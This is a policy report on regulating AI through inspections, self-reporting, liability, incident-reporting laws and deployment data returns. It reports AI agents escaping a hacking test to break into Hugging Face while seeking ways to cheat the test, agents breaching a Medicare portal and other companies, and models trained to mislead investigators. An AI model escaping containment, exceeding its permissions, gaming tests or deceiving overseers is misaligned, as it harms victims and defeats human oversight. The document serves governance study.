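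The three-audit figure also assumes that the audits are independent. If auditors miss a fault because the developer never shows them the logs of internal use, they will miss it every year. The firm may even hide the fault deliberately. *Endogenous Inspectability* (Heyes, 1994) describes factories that could build "sanitised areas", redundant parts of a plant that exist only for inspectors to look at. If the company with 20 controls added 20 harmless ones, an auditor who still sampled eight at random would have half the chance of finding the fault. A regulator can choose its own sample from a complete list of the firm's systems, but only if it has required the firm to provide one.

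A regulator can also use what it already knows about each firm. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) describe the economist Winston Harrington's model, in which the regulator adjusts inspections and penalties to a firm's past record. A firm may then comply even when the penalty it can expect today is small, because a breach would bring closer scrutiny later. A start-up that can close and reopen under another name has much less reason to protect its record.

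### When firms report themselves

A firm often knows about a breach long before any inspector could. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) analyses when the firm will report it. A firm that reports pays a penalty *r* for certain, while one that stays silent pays the full fine only if the regulator discovers the breach. If the firm knows about the breach and is indifferent to risk, it reports when *r* is no more than the expected penalty for silence. With a 5% chance of discovery and a fine of €600 million, that limit is €30 million.

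The 5% is the chance that the regulator discovers a breach, not the chance that it inspects the firm. If the regulator inspects 5% of firms but finds only a quarter of the breaches at those firms, the chance of discovery is 1.25% and the limit falls to €7.5 million.

A penalty low enough to encourage firms to report breaches may be too low to prevent breaches. The firm in the inspection game gains €60 million by skipping its tests. If it can report the breach for €30 million, it will skip the tests, report, and keep the other €30 million. To deter the firm, the regulator needs at least a 10% chance of discovering the breach. It could then charge up to €60 million for a reported breach without discouraging reports. Kaplow and Shavell argue that reporting can save money while leaving deterrence unchanged. Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms are in breach and the regulator inspects 5% of firms at €2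 million each. If the 100 report themselves, the regulator has to inspect only 5% of the remaining 900. It avoids five inspections, which saves €10 million, so it comes out ahead if handling each report costs less than about €100,000. Early reports may also help the regulator limit the damage, as Kaplow and Shavell note for toxic spills.

The firm will also consider the customers it might lose and the lawsuits it might face if it reports a breach. If publicity would cost it €25 million whenever the breach came out, the highest penalty at which it would still report falls from €30 million to about €6 million. If those losses exceeded roughly €32 million, the firm would stay silent even if reporting carried no penalty. This is a strong argument for keeping some reports confidential. Achim and Knoepfle find that the penalty should be lower for early disclosure, since otherwise a firm will wait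 in the hope of fixing the problem before the next inspection.

Reports are least reliable when nobody is checking. A firm that has almost no chance of being caught in a lie will tell the truth only if the penalty for doing so is close to zero. Achim and Knoepfle cite the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. To save money, America's aviation regulator had increasingly let manufacturers certify their own aircraft, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work. A congressional investigation largely blamed "grossly insufficient oversight".

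No penalty can make a firm report something it does not know about. Kaplow and Shavell list such ignorance among the reasons firms do not report, and give the example of a firm that does not realise it is using a regulated chemical. The AI developers that found overlooked incidents in 2026 could not have reported them earlier for the same reason. A regulator that wants reports of such incidents must first require firms to keep logs and review them.

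### Checking some claims and assuming the worst about others

A firm that answers every question may still not be telling the truth, and checking every answer is expensive. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies this problem for investors who can learn a firm's profits only through a costly audit. If the parties must fix in advance which results will lead to an audit, the best contract resembles an ordinary bond. The firm promises a fixed sum, and investors audit it only if it says it cannot pay. They therefore check only claims that would reduce what the firm owes them.

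A regulator could require every developer above a certain size to adopt a full set of safeguards by default, such as strict security for the model's parameters and outside testing before release. A developer that accepted them would not have to prove anything about its model. One that said its model was too weak to need them would have to pay for an independent examination, and until that was done the regulator would assume the model needed them. Scoring could follow the same principle, by assuming the worst about any fact a firm has not disclosed.

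Kaplow and Shavell reach a compatible result for breaches of differing severity. In their best scheme, the regulator most often examines firms that report nothing wrong, and does not examine those that admit the most harmful acts. The model leaves out visits to repair the damage, which a supervisor might still make. Townsend also shows that random checks can do better than a fixed rule about which claims to check. If 50 developers claim an exemption, examining ten at random may be enough to deter false claims, provided the penalty is large.

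In Townsend's model, an audit always reveals the truth, but a test of an AI model may miss a dangerous ability. An exemption based on that test would then free a dangerous model from the safeguard. For some abilities, there may be no accepted test. No developer could then earn the exemption, and the worst-case assumption would subject harmless models to the full safeguard too. That may be reasonable if the safeguard is a second lock on a server room, but it is much harder to defend if the safeguard is a ban on release.

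### Prior approval and liability

Reports and inspections support rules that apply before anyone is hurt. A government could instead wait for harm and make whoever caused it pay. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four considerations in choosing between the two approaches: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

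An advantage of liability is that it lets the firm, which usually knows its product best, decide how much care to take. If a bank's AI agent charges customers the wrong fee, they can see the loss on their statements, they know whom to sue, and the bank can pay, so officials have little need to approve the agent beforehand. But few people who get wrong advice about welfare benefits from an AI assistant will trace their small losses to it, so the developer can expect to pay for almost none of the harm.

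Liability fails for a different reason when the harm is far larger than the developer can pay. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell assumes that a firm weighs the cost of care against the smaller of the harm and its total assets, multiplied by the chance of a lawsuit. Suppose a developer with assets of €600 million has a model that could cause €10 billion of damage, and a €60 million safeguard would reduce the chance of that accident by one percentage point. The safeguard is worth €100 million to society but saves the developer at most 1% of €600 million, or €6 million, so the developer will not buy it. Raising the damages to €20 billion would not change this, because the developer could not pay them.

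A fine for the missing safeguard can still work, because it has to outweigh only the €60 million that the developer saves, not the €10 billion of harm. A fine of €600 million is enough if the chance of discovery is slightly above 10%. For harms too large for any fine to cover, the regulator should therefore penalise the missing safeguard before an accident happens.

If a developer expects to gain €1 billion by releasing a model ahead of its rivals, a fine of €600 million will not stop it even if discovery is certain. The regulator then needs to require the developer to show that safeguards are in place before release, and it needs a way to stop a developer that goes ahead without approval. In Shavell's model, however, the regulator cannot tell firms apart, so it sets one approval standard for all of them, suited to the average risk. As a result, firms with harmless uses spend too much on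 care and the most dangerous firms spend too little.

For this reason, Shavell usually favours using both regulation and liability. The regulator can then set a lower minimum standard than it would with regulation alone, because the threat of lawsuits pushes the riskier firms to do more. But if firms have few enough assets, or are unlikely enough to be sued, liability adds nothing and the regulator has to rely on the standard.

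Shavell also considers the case where the regulator knows something that firms do not about the risk. System-wide risk is a good example, because a pharmacy may not know that the city's other pharmacies depend on the same AI model. A requirement to keep a fallback system could therefore make sense even if each pharmacy could easily pay for its own failures.

Prior approval also needs an event the regulator can see, such as a product launch, but internal deployment often has none. The regulator could instead tie approval to a large increase in computing power, or approve a range of changes and inspect at random to check whether the developer has stayed within it.

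### Actors the regulator cannot identify

Fines, lawsuits and penalties for failing to report all depend on finding the person responsible. If someone downloads an open-weight model, retrains it on a private machine and uses it to attack a hospital, the hospital will report the attack, but the regulator may never learn who carried it out. As the chance of identifying the attacker falls towards zero, so does the expected penalty, however large the fine.

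Kaplow and Shavell distinguish an ordinary inspection from this situation, in which the authorities know that an offence took place and are looking for the offender. One truthful confession then ends the search. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that the discount for confessing should be larger when the authorities have less evidence. With a 5% chance of finding the offender and a penalty worth €600 million, the discount would have to be €570 million. That might persuade a company whose engineer had let a model out by mistake, but probably not a criminal abroad who thinks there is no chance of discovery.

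For an open-weight model, the last decision made by somebody identifiable is the developer's decision to publish the parameters. A regulator that wanted to control misuse would have to assess the model at that point, assuming that some users will remove its safeguards and that nobody will be able to recall it. Most people who download a model mean no harm, and refusing publication would deny it to all of them, so this approach is easiest to justify for models whose misuse could do exceptional damage. For other models, and for those already published, a regulator can do more by helping likely victims protect themselves, for example by warning hospitals about the weaknesses that attackers exploit.

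## Which AI incidents should firms have to report?

A regulator can warn hospitals about a weakness in an AI model only after somebody has reported it. In aviation, medicine and nuclear power, regulators learn about many safety problems from incident reports, in which a firm, an employee or a member of the public describes what went wrong. An incident caused harm, while a near miss could have but did not. What the regulator hears about depends on how the law defines a reportable event. In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of several companies and at least one government, but Fischer and Presta (2026) found in *AI Goes Off Script* that none of these break-ins clearly met the definition that California, New York and Illinois use.

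In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) argue for incident reporting. Many risks of general-purpose models depend on who uses them and for what, so tests before release cannot find them all. Developers also know far more about these risks than officials do, and a firm has less discretion when it reports an event than when it assesses its own risks. Licensing and routine audits need more money and staff than incident reporting does. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million, while Amazon's investment in Anthropic alone was $4 billion. Reports may also show that a feared harm is rare, which would spare firms an unnecessary rule.

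Medicine provides some evidence that incident reports can reveal harms that testing misses. RADAR, a partnership set up in 1998, investigated reports of drug side effects and found reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials had not detected. But a hundred complaints about one AI model may mean that it is dangerous, or only that a hundred million people use it. Gailmard and colleagues concede that regulators need usage figures to tell the difference.

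### Seven design choices

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It describes reporting systems in terms of seven choices.

| Choice | Options | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning from failures, or holding firms to account | NASA collects pilots' reports for learning |
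| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies or others; a regulator or another body | Farm workers, doctors and poison control centres all report pesticide harm |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | The EU AI Act puts safety and rights under one definition |
| How far the danger developed | A flaw, a flaw exposed to real conditions, a near miss or actual harm | Nuclear operators can report flaws as well as events |
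| Obligation | Voluntary or mandatory | Hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | NASA removes names from reports |
| What follows | Sharing, publication, an audit or regulatory action | The Coast Guard's response centre passes reports to the agency concerned |

The purpose of a reporting system constrains most of the other choices about its design. A regulator that wants to learn from mistakes has to promise confidentiality and limit punishment so that firms will be candid, while one that wants to hold firms to account needs names and the power to act. Wei and Heim found few systems that do both, because people who expect a fine are reluctant to describe their own errors.

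In American aviation, airlines must report certain accidents to the regulator, while pilots and other staff can send voluntary reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. With some exceptions, the regulator cannot use those voluntary reports for enforcement. NASA has received more than two million of them since 1975. But when the rail regulator copied the scheme, with NASA again running it, only 23 of some 800 railway companies took part, and some of those later left because they thought it ineffective. AI developers may be more like the railways. They compete hard, guard technical details and have almost no unions, whereas unions help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. A purely voluntary scheme for AI would therefore probably miss many incidents.

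People who notice harm usually tell whoever is closest to them. In a European Commission poll, consumers with a faulty product told the shop or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency only 10%. For AI, the nearest firm is often the deployer, which the state laws do not require to report. If five pharmacies did report outages on the same morning, a form with fields for the model and its supplier would reveal the common cause.

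The wording of reporting rules matters too, because firms exploit gaps. American states once exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies did not report thefts even when the criminals had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches were 13.1% lower in states that closed this loophole. Car makers faced vague rules on which defects counted as safety-related, and they denied that particular defects qualified. One later recalled its cars for the faults it had disputed.

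Gailmard and colleagues would at first require developers to report only severe events, leave other reports voluntary, and widen the requirement as the agency gains experience. They would also use existing channels where possible, so that a fault in an AI medical device is reported to the drug and device regulator. Creating new channels could duplicate requirements, as in American cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies impose at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. But if the law covers only disasters, the agency may receive no reports and so gain no experience to guide a wider requirement.

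### What the law requires in California, New York and the EU

California and New York define a "critical safety incident" in the same words, as the copy of California's statute at Counsel Stack, a legal research site, and the New York State Senate's text show. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
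- A catastrophic risk, with its threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, materialises and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

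Deception is the only kind of reportable incident that doesn't require someone to have been harmed. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires firms to report what it calls a "serious incident".

| | California | New York | EU, for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force |
| Who reports | Any developer of a frontier model | Any developer of a frontier model | Developers of models with systemic risk |
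| What counts | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours from concluding, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" |
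| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | New office in the Department of Financial Services; police or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | The AI Office |
| What follows | Official review, a yearly anonymised summary and possible civil penalties | Official review, a yearly anonymised summary and possible civil penalties | The AI Office can investigate, but the Act does not require an independent investigation |

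Illinois will also use the 72-hour deadline from 2027. New York's wording is stricter than California's in another way, because the deadline starts once a developer has the facts, even if it has not yet concluded that an incident occurred. The penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but they apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but do not face these penalties.

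California requires only four items in an incident report, according to Counsel Stack's text of the rules: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. New York requires the same four. Neither state requires a developer to explain the cause or say what it has done to prevent a repeat, though New York's office can require this by regulation.

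California and New York both exempt the reports from public-records requests. Members of the public can also file reports, and California already has an online portal for them, described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. California's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, and New York's is due a year later.

California defines an incident more broadly when it protects employees who report one than when it requires firms to report. Under Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, the theft of a model's parameters counts for employees if it leads to property damage, even when nobody is hurt. An employee could therefore be legally protected for reporting a theft that the company may lawfully leave unreported.

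### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Two of them escaped from the closed test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for information to help them cheat on the test. The models ran as many separate agents, which coordinated through a message board without human involvement. About 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED reported that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment.

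Hugging Face noticed the break-in and stopped it without help. KQED reported that OpenAI traced the attack to its own test only days later. OpenAI then disclosed the incident, published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. It fell short of the definition because nobody died or was injured and there is no sign that the damage approached $1 billion, even though the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and OpenAI had lost control of them.

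It is harder to say whether the deception clause required OpenAI to report the incident. OpenAI had designed the test to provoke hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests may not apply. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI had to report if the agents deceived it while escaping and the attack showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI considers the answer "far from clear". OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law.

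The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would remove most of this uncertainty. According to the blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's parameters, deception of the developer, and loss of control. The Hugging Face attack would almost certainly count as loss of control.

In Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, consider the incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta cite the same article for a more doubtful view, noting that the attack caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident: death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property.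 The European Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding.

Because OpenAI chose to notify, no one had to decide at the time whether notification was required. The AI Office then judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an inquiry, so the question may come up again.

### When the firm does not notice

Hugging Face noticed the intruders, but sometimes neither the developer nor the victim realises at the time that anything has happened. Suppose that during a test in July, a developer's model sends a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website. The police take it for spam, and the developer finds it in the logs only two months later.

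No current deadline would bring such a tip to light sooner. It is far too minor to be a critical safety incident, and under the California statute the 15 days run from discovery in any case (though an analysis for the California State Assembly describes them as running from the incident). Under such a rule, a firm that reads its logs every quarter can wait until October to report what a firm that reads them every day may have to report in July.

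If the reporting deadline ran from the incident rather than its discovery, it would punish firms for missing incidents they could not have known about. A regulator could require developers to review their logs at set intervals and to include the dates of both the incident and its discovery in every report. It could then see which firms were slow to notice incidents. California's form includes the date of the incident but not the date of its discovery.

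Firms can also be slow to report incidents after they discover them. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

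Wei and Heim suggest requiring firms to send a brief notice soon after discovering a severe incident and the details later. California and New York let developers amend a report but do not require them to.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* in September 2026 in response to the summer's break-ins. The brief makes seven recommendations to US and EU lawmakers, and each has drawbacks.

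GovAI would require firms to report near misses too, which could overwhelm the agency that receives the reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses in healthcare are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At that ratio, an office that now expects 20 reports a year could receive up to 6,000 more. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law, already treats how to sort incident information as one of the early decisions that will shape the state's system for years.

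A narrower definition of a near miss would help. Developers could report every case in which a model took an unauthorised action outside the company's own systems, whether or not it did damage. This would cover Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and a false tip to the police, but not the many times a control stops an agent as intended. Firms could just count those in their regular returns.

The brief also recommends requiring reports of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The state laws do not exclude internal use, and their reporting forms include a question about it, but most such incidents fall below the laws' harm thresholds. Developers can fairly object that safety tests are meant to provoke bad behaviour, and that a duty to report all of it would penalise those who test hardest. The objection is much weaker once an agent has reached somebody else's server. Widening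 the definition in these two ways is the most important of the seven recommendations, because an investigation or a safe harbour does little good if nobody has to report the event.

GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI's case led to a voluntary one, but GovAI finds that the limited scope of such investigations has left important questions unanswered. One precedent is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents but has no power to regulate. Companies cooperate partly because those that take part get access to what the investigators learn.

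Anyone investigating an AI incident would need to see the model and its logs, which developers regard as trade secrets. Confidentiality rules could protect those secrets, but access would not guarantee that investigators could explain the incident. Matias and Zhang argue that models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for successful behaviour, have an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that there is no reliable scientific method for minimising the problem. There are also no agreed standards for analysing AI incidents.

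GovAI also proposes more reliable attribution of agents, which would make it easier to trace an agent to the firm that runs it. This might have shortened the days-long gap between Hugging Face discovering the attack and OpenAI realising that its own test was responsible. But criminals will remove identifiers from their agents, and an agent that breaks out of a test may lose its identifier. The measure would still be useful, mostly for accidents at firms that are willing to be identified.

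Tracing an incident also requires records, so GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve. Logs are expensive to store, often contain personal information, and can become evidence in a lawsuit. Wei and Heim note that firms worried about litigation may deliberately keep fewer records, which is a good reason to set a legal minimum. A legislature could limit the privacy risk by requiring long storage for internal test logs, which should contain little customer data, and shorter storage for customers' conversations.

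Legal exposure also discourages reporting. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports could not be used in court. GovAI proposes piloting "safe harbor" arrangements, which would shield firms from some of the consequences if they report early and candidly.

Such protection could let a careless firm escape punishment by confessing in time, so Gailmard and colleagues would withhold it in cases of wilful negligence or misconduct. Lawmakers could also protect only the report, leaving victims free to sue over the harm using other evidence. The failure of the rail scheme shows that legal protection may not be enough to get firms to take part, so a pilot is a sensible way to start.

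The last recommendation is that developers plan how to fix the failure, officials check whether they have done so, and the whole industry learns the lessons. Publishing a weakness before other firms have repaired it would help attackers, so cybersecurity researchers usually tell the affected companies first and the public later. The wait may be longer with AI. A software flaw can be patched, but Wei and Heim point out that unsafe model behaviour is probabilistic and harder to remove.

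The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information with each other about exploitable flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. The institute found it unclear how members use the agreement. A regulator could reasonably ask to receive the same information.

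### Estimating what goes unreported

Even under a better law, some incidents will go unreported, and a regulator cannot tell how many from the number of reports. It can estimate the total by comparing two separately compiled lists of incidents, a method biologists use to count animals.

Suppose that in one year firms report 60 incidents, and that journalists, researchers and victims find 40. Twelve incidents are on both lists. The firms therefore reported 12 of the 40 incidents that outsiders found, or 30%. If they also reported 30% of all the others, their 60 reports are 30% of the total, which must be 200. The general formula multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the overlap:

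60 × 40 / 12 = 200

The two lists together contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different incidents, so an estimated 112 are on neither list. This estimate is rough because so few incidents appear on both lists. The estimated total would have been 267 with an overlap of 9, and 160 with an overlap of 15.

The formula assumes that incidents on one list are no more likely than other incidents to be on the second. Real lists will often violate this assumption, because firms and journalists are both more likely to notice conspicuous incidents. Suppose there are in fact 360 incidents, of which 60 are conspicuous and 300 are quiet.

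| | Actual number | Firms report | Outsiders find | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 60 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Quiet | 300 | 30 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 360 | 60 | 40 | 12 |

Within each group, the lists are independent. For example, firms report half of all conspicuous incidents and half of the conspicuous incidents that outsiders find. But the totals are still 60, 40 and 12, so the formula again gives 200 when the true number is 360. The conspicuous incidents inflate the overlap, which makes the firms' reporting look more complete than it is.

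A regulator that can sort incidents by how visible they are should estimate the number in each group separately. Here that gives 30 × 20 / 10 = 60 and 30 × 20 / 2 = 300, which add up to the correct total of 360. Sorting does not help with incidents that neither firms nor outsiders could ever find, because those appear on neither list and so do not change the estimate.

One list can also influence the other. When a company discloses an incident because a newspaper has called about it, as Google did, the overlap grows and the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high if outsiders leave out incidents that firms have already disclosed, or if whoever compares the lists misses that two descriptions refer to the same event.

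Aviation shows that collecting reports from several sources can capture most incidents. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States were being reported. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added information to another 7%.

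The comparison is harder for AI because reports are confidential. California and New York will publish only anonymised totals, so outside researchers cannot match their own lists against the states', and state officials would have to do it. California's portal accepts reports from both developers and the public, so the Office of Emergency Services could have both lists in one place, but the law requires it to review only the developers' reports.

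## What data about deployment should firms supply regularly?

To judge how risky AI agents are, a regulator needs to know how many tasks they carry out, because even a complete list of incidents leaves out the tasks that went well. Suppose agents cause 50 incidents in a year. That is one incident in 20,000 tasks if they carried out one million, but one in 20 million if they carried out one billion. At the higher rate, a billion tasks would produce 50,000 incidents.

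Trends can mislead in the same way. If incidents double while the number of tasks grows tenfold, agents cause 80% fewer incidents per task, but the public suffers twice as much harm.

An empty list of incidents is especially hard to interpret, because a regulator can learn almost nothing from it without knowing how many tasks the system performed. If nothing has gone wrong in *n* independent tasks, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. That limit is about one failure in 333 tasks after 1,000 tasks without a failure, and about one in 333,000 after a million.

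Incident reports also come only after something has gone wrong. If ten pharmacies move their ordering to the same AI model over two years, each move increases the number that would close at the same time if the model failed, but there is nothing to report until it does. To see this risk building up, a regulator needs a periodic return, which is a standard set of data that firms send at fixed intervals.

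### A model return

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) suggests data that governments could request from AI companies, such as the volume of use in each industry and the minutes per month that a model is unavailable. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators internationally, lists indicators for finance in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). A general return could combine these lists in seven fields. In the table, a host is the company whose servers run the model, which may be the developer or a cloud provider.

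| Field | What to report | Risk it reveals | Who can supply it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models in use | Name, version and host of each model, and any retraining | Many firms depend on one model | Deployers | Compare with hosts' customer lists |
| Scale | Tasks per quarter, with actions such as payments counted separately | Fast growth; also gives incident rates | Hosts, or deployers that run their own models | Compare the host's count with the deployer's |
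| Type of use | Purpose, and what would stop if the system failed | Reliance on AI in essential services | Deployers | Read a random sample of logs |
| Agents' permissions | What agents can read, change or spend without approval, and how often controls stopped them | Agents can do serious damage before anyone steps in | Deployers | Inspect access settings and attempt a forbidden action in a test copy |
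| Internal deployment | Models in use inside the developer, number of agents, their permissions and computing power | Loss of control, or dangerous abilities, before release | Developers | Compare with data-centre records; visit; interview staff |
| Suppliers | The companies behind each AI service, including suppliers' own suppliers | Dependence on a company that no deployer deals with directly | Deployers and their suppliers | Read contracts and put the same question to suppliers |
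| Fallbacks | What the firm would switch to, how long it would take, and when it last tried | Firms have no alternative, or all have the same one | Deployers | Watch a rehearsal |

The scale field needs a fixed definition of a task. A firm that started counting one job as ten tasks would cut its reported incident rate by 90% without making anything safer. Reading a calendar and transferring money also carry different risks, so the return should separately count actions that change something outside the system.

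For most models, both the deployer that sends a request and the host that receives it can count it, so a supervisor can compare their reports. If an insurer reports two million requests in a quarter and the host records five million from the insurer's account, one of them has miscounted, or the insurer's employees are using the model for something that its managers don't know about. Tax authorities similarly compare the wages that employers report with the income that workers declare. This comparison isn't possible when a deployer runs an open-weight model on its own machines, because no second company has a count.

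The answers on fallbacks become useful only when the regulator combines them. Suppose six of ten firms use model A and name model B as their fallback, while the other four use B and name A. Each firm's plan is sensible on its own, but if A fails, B has to serve ten firms instead of four and may fail under the load. If the same cloud company hosts both models, an outage there would make all ten plans fail. A regulator could later use the same data to design a stress test.

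Outages can also reveal dependence that firms have not reported. The Financial Stability Board cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that ChatGPT outages coincided with changes in trading volume and in the variability of share returns. A regulator could compare a host's outage records with the service records of firms that claim not to need its model. If a firm's call centre slows down whenever the model does, the firm should probably correct what it reported to the regulator.

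Firms could report scale and permissions quarterly, since both can change quickly, and the other fields yearly. They should also report a change of main model or supplier when it happens, because if a pharmacy chain switched models in February, a yearly return would not show it until the following January.

### Summaries of internal use in California

California's frontier AI law already requires something like a regular report on internal deployment. Large developers must provide risk summaries every quarter or on another reasonable schedule that they specify.

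The law doesn't prescribe a format or require any figures. One developer could send ten pages about what its agents can change, while another sends a paragraph concluding that the risk is low. The state couldn't compare the two, and might struggle to track either developer over time. It would learn much more if every summary included a few numbers: how many agents run inside the company, how many of them can change code or start training runs without approval, how much computing power they use, and how often controls have stopped them.

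Those numbers would also help California deal with recursive self-improvement, which Ziosi and colleagues define as AI taking over AI research completely. In the Carnegie Endowment's report on the law, they expect the state to face this problem. A rise in the share of research computing that agents control would be an early sign of it, visible inside developers long before any customer noticed.

### The British survey of AI in finance

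Financial supervisors have the most experience of asking deployers about AI. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, have run four surveys on the subject. Firms answer voluntarily (Whittaker, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, 2026). The latest survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), appeared in October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies responded, and 105 completed the full version, which had detailed questions about agents.

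| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems that third parties implemented | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| The same share among highly material systems | – | 35% | 53% |
| Systems that firms rate as highly material | – | 16% | 7% |

The regulators warn that the survey's sample and scope have changed, so the trends are approximate. The last row shows that the share of highly material systems fell by more than half, but their number rose, according to Wraight (2026) in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. The total number of reported systems must therefore have more than doubled.

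Of the 105 firms that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed agents. Most firms used them to support human decisions, but 46% had agents that could act within fixed rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval only for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers within the next year. These answers are the closest published data from any regulator to the permissions field, but they describe categories of agent rather than what a particular agent can spend.

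Wraight found that ten firms accounted for 43% of all reported systems, while almost half of the firms had ten systems or fewer. A regulator could therefore ask a few large firms for a long return and everyone else for a one-page return. Only 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the third-party AI they used, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves, and some 81% relied on assurances from vendors and on contracts. Many deployers could not fill in the supplier field properly, so suppliers need to file returns too.

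Some firms may also lack the data for other fields. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms in the full survey had company-wide AI policies or standards, but only about half monitored their systems continuously or reviewed them periodically.

The survey also measured concentration. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported. In 2024, the three most common model providers accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms named, up from 18% two years earlier. But both figures are based on the number of relationships, not on usage, so a bank that sends a provider ten million requests a day has the same weight as one that sends ten. The number of AI systems cannot serve as the denominator for incidents either, because a chatbot that answers a million customers and a tool that one analyst opens once a month each count as one system.

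Britain has acted on this kind of dependence. The Treasury has designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Regulators were due to begin overseeing the four designated firms' services to the financial sector in July 2026.

### Indicators for the whole financial system

In early 2025, the Financial Stability Board asked its members how they monitored AI, and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Surveys were their most common method, and most data collections were voluntary. Fewer than half the respondents collected data every year, and none collected it more often. Authorities found it much easier to learn whether firms used AI than to learn what risks resulted.

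The board then proposed indicators for each of the main risks:

- **Adoption:** inventories of AI uses by activity, type of AI and importance, with patents and job advertisements as rough substitutes.
- **Dependence on suppliers:** the number of critical services that rest on a single provider or on closely connected ones, the time and cost of switching, and the share of the financial sector's assets held by firms whose critical operations need third-party AI.
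- **Similar behaviour in markets:** the number of firms using each popular model or source of training data, and how much autonomy AI has in trading.
- **Cyber risk:** AI-related attacks on financial firms, and incidents inside firms and at their suppliers.
- **Faulty models and weak governance:** the share of AI among a firm's models, problems that supervisors have found, and the extent of automated decisions.
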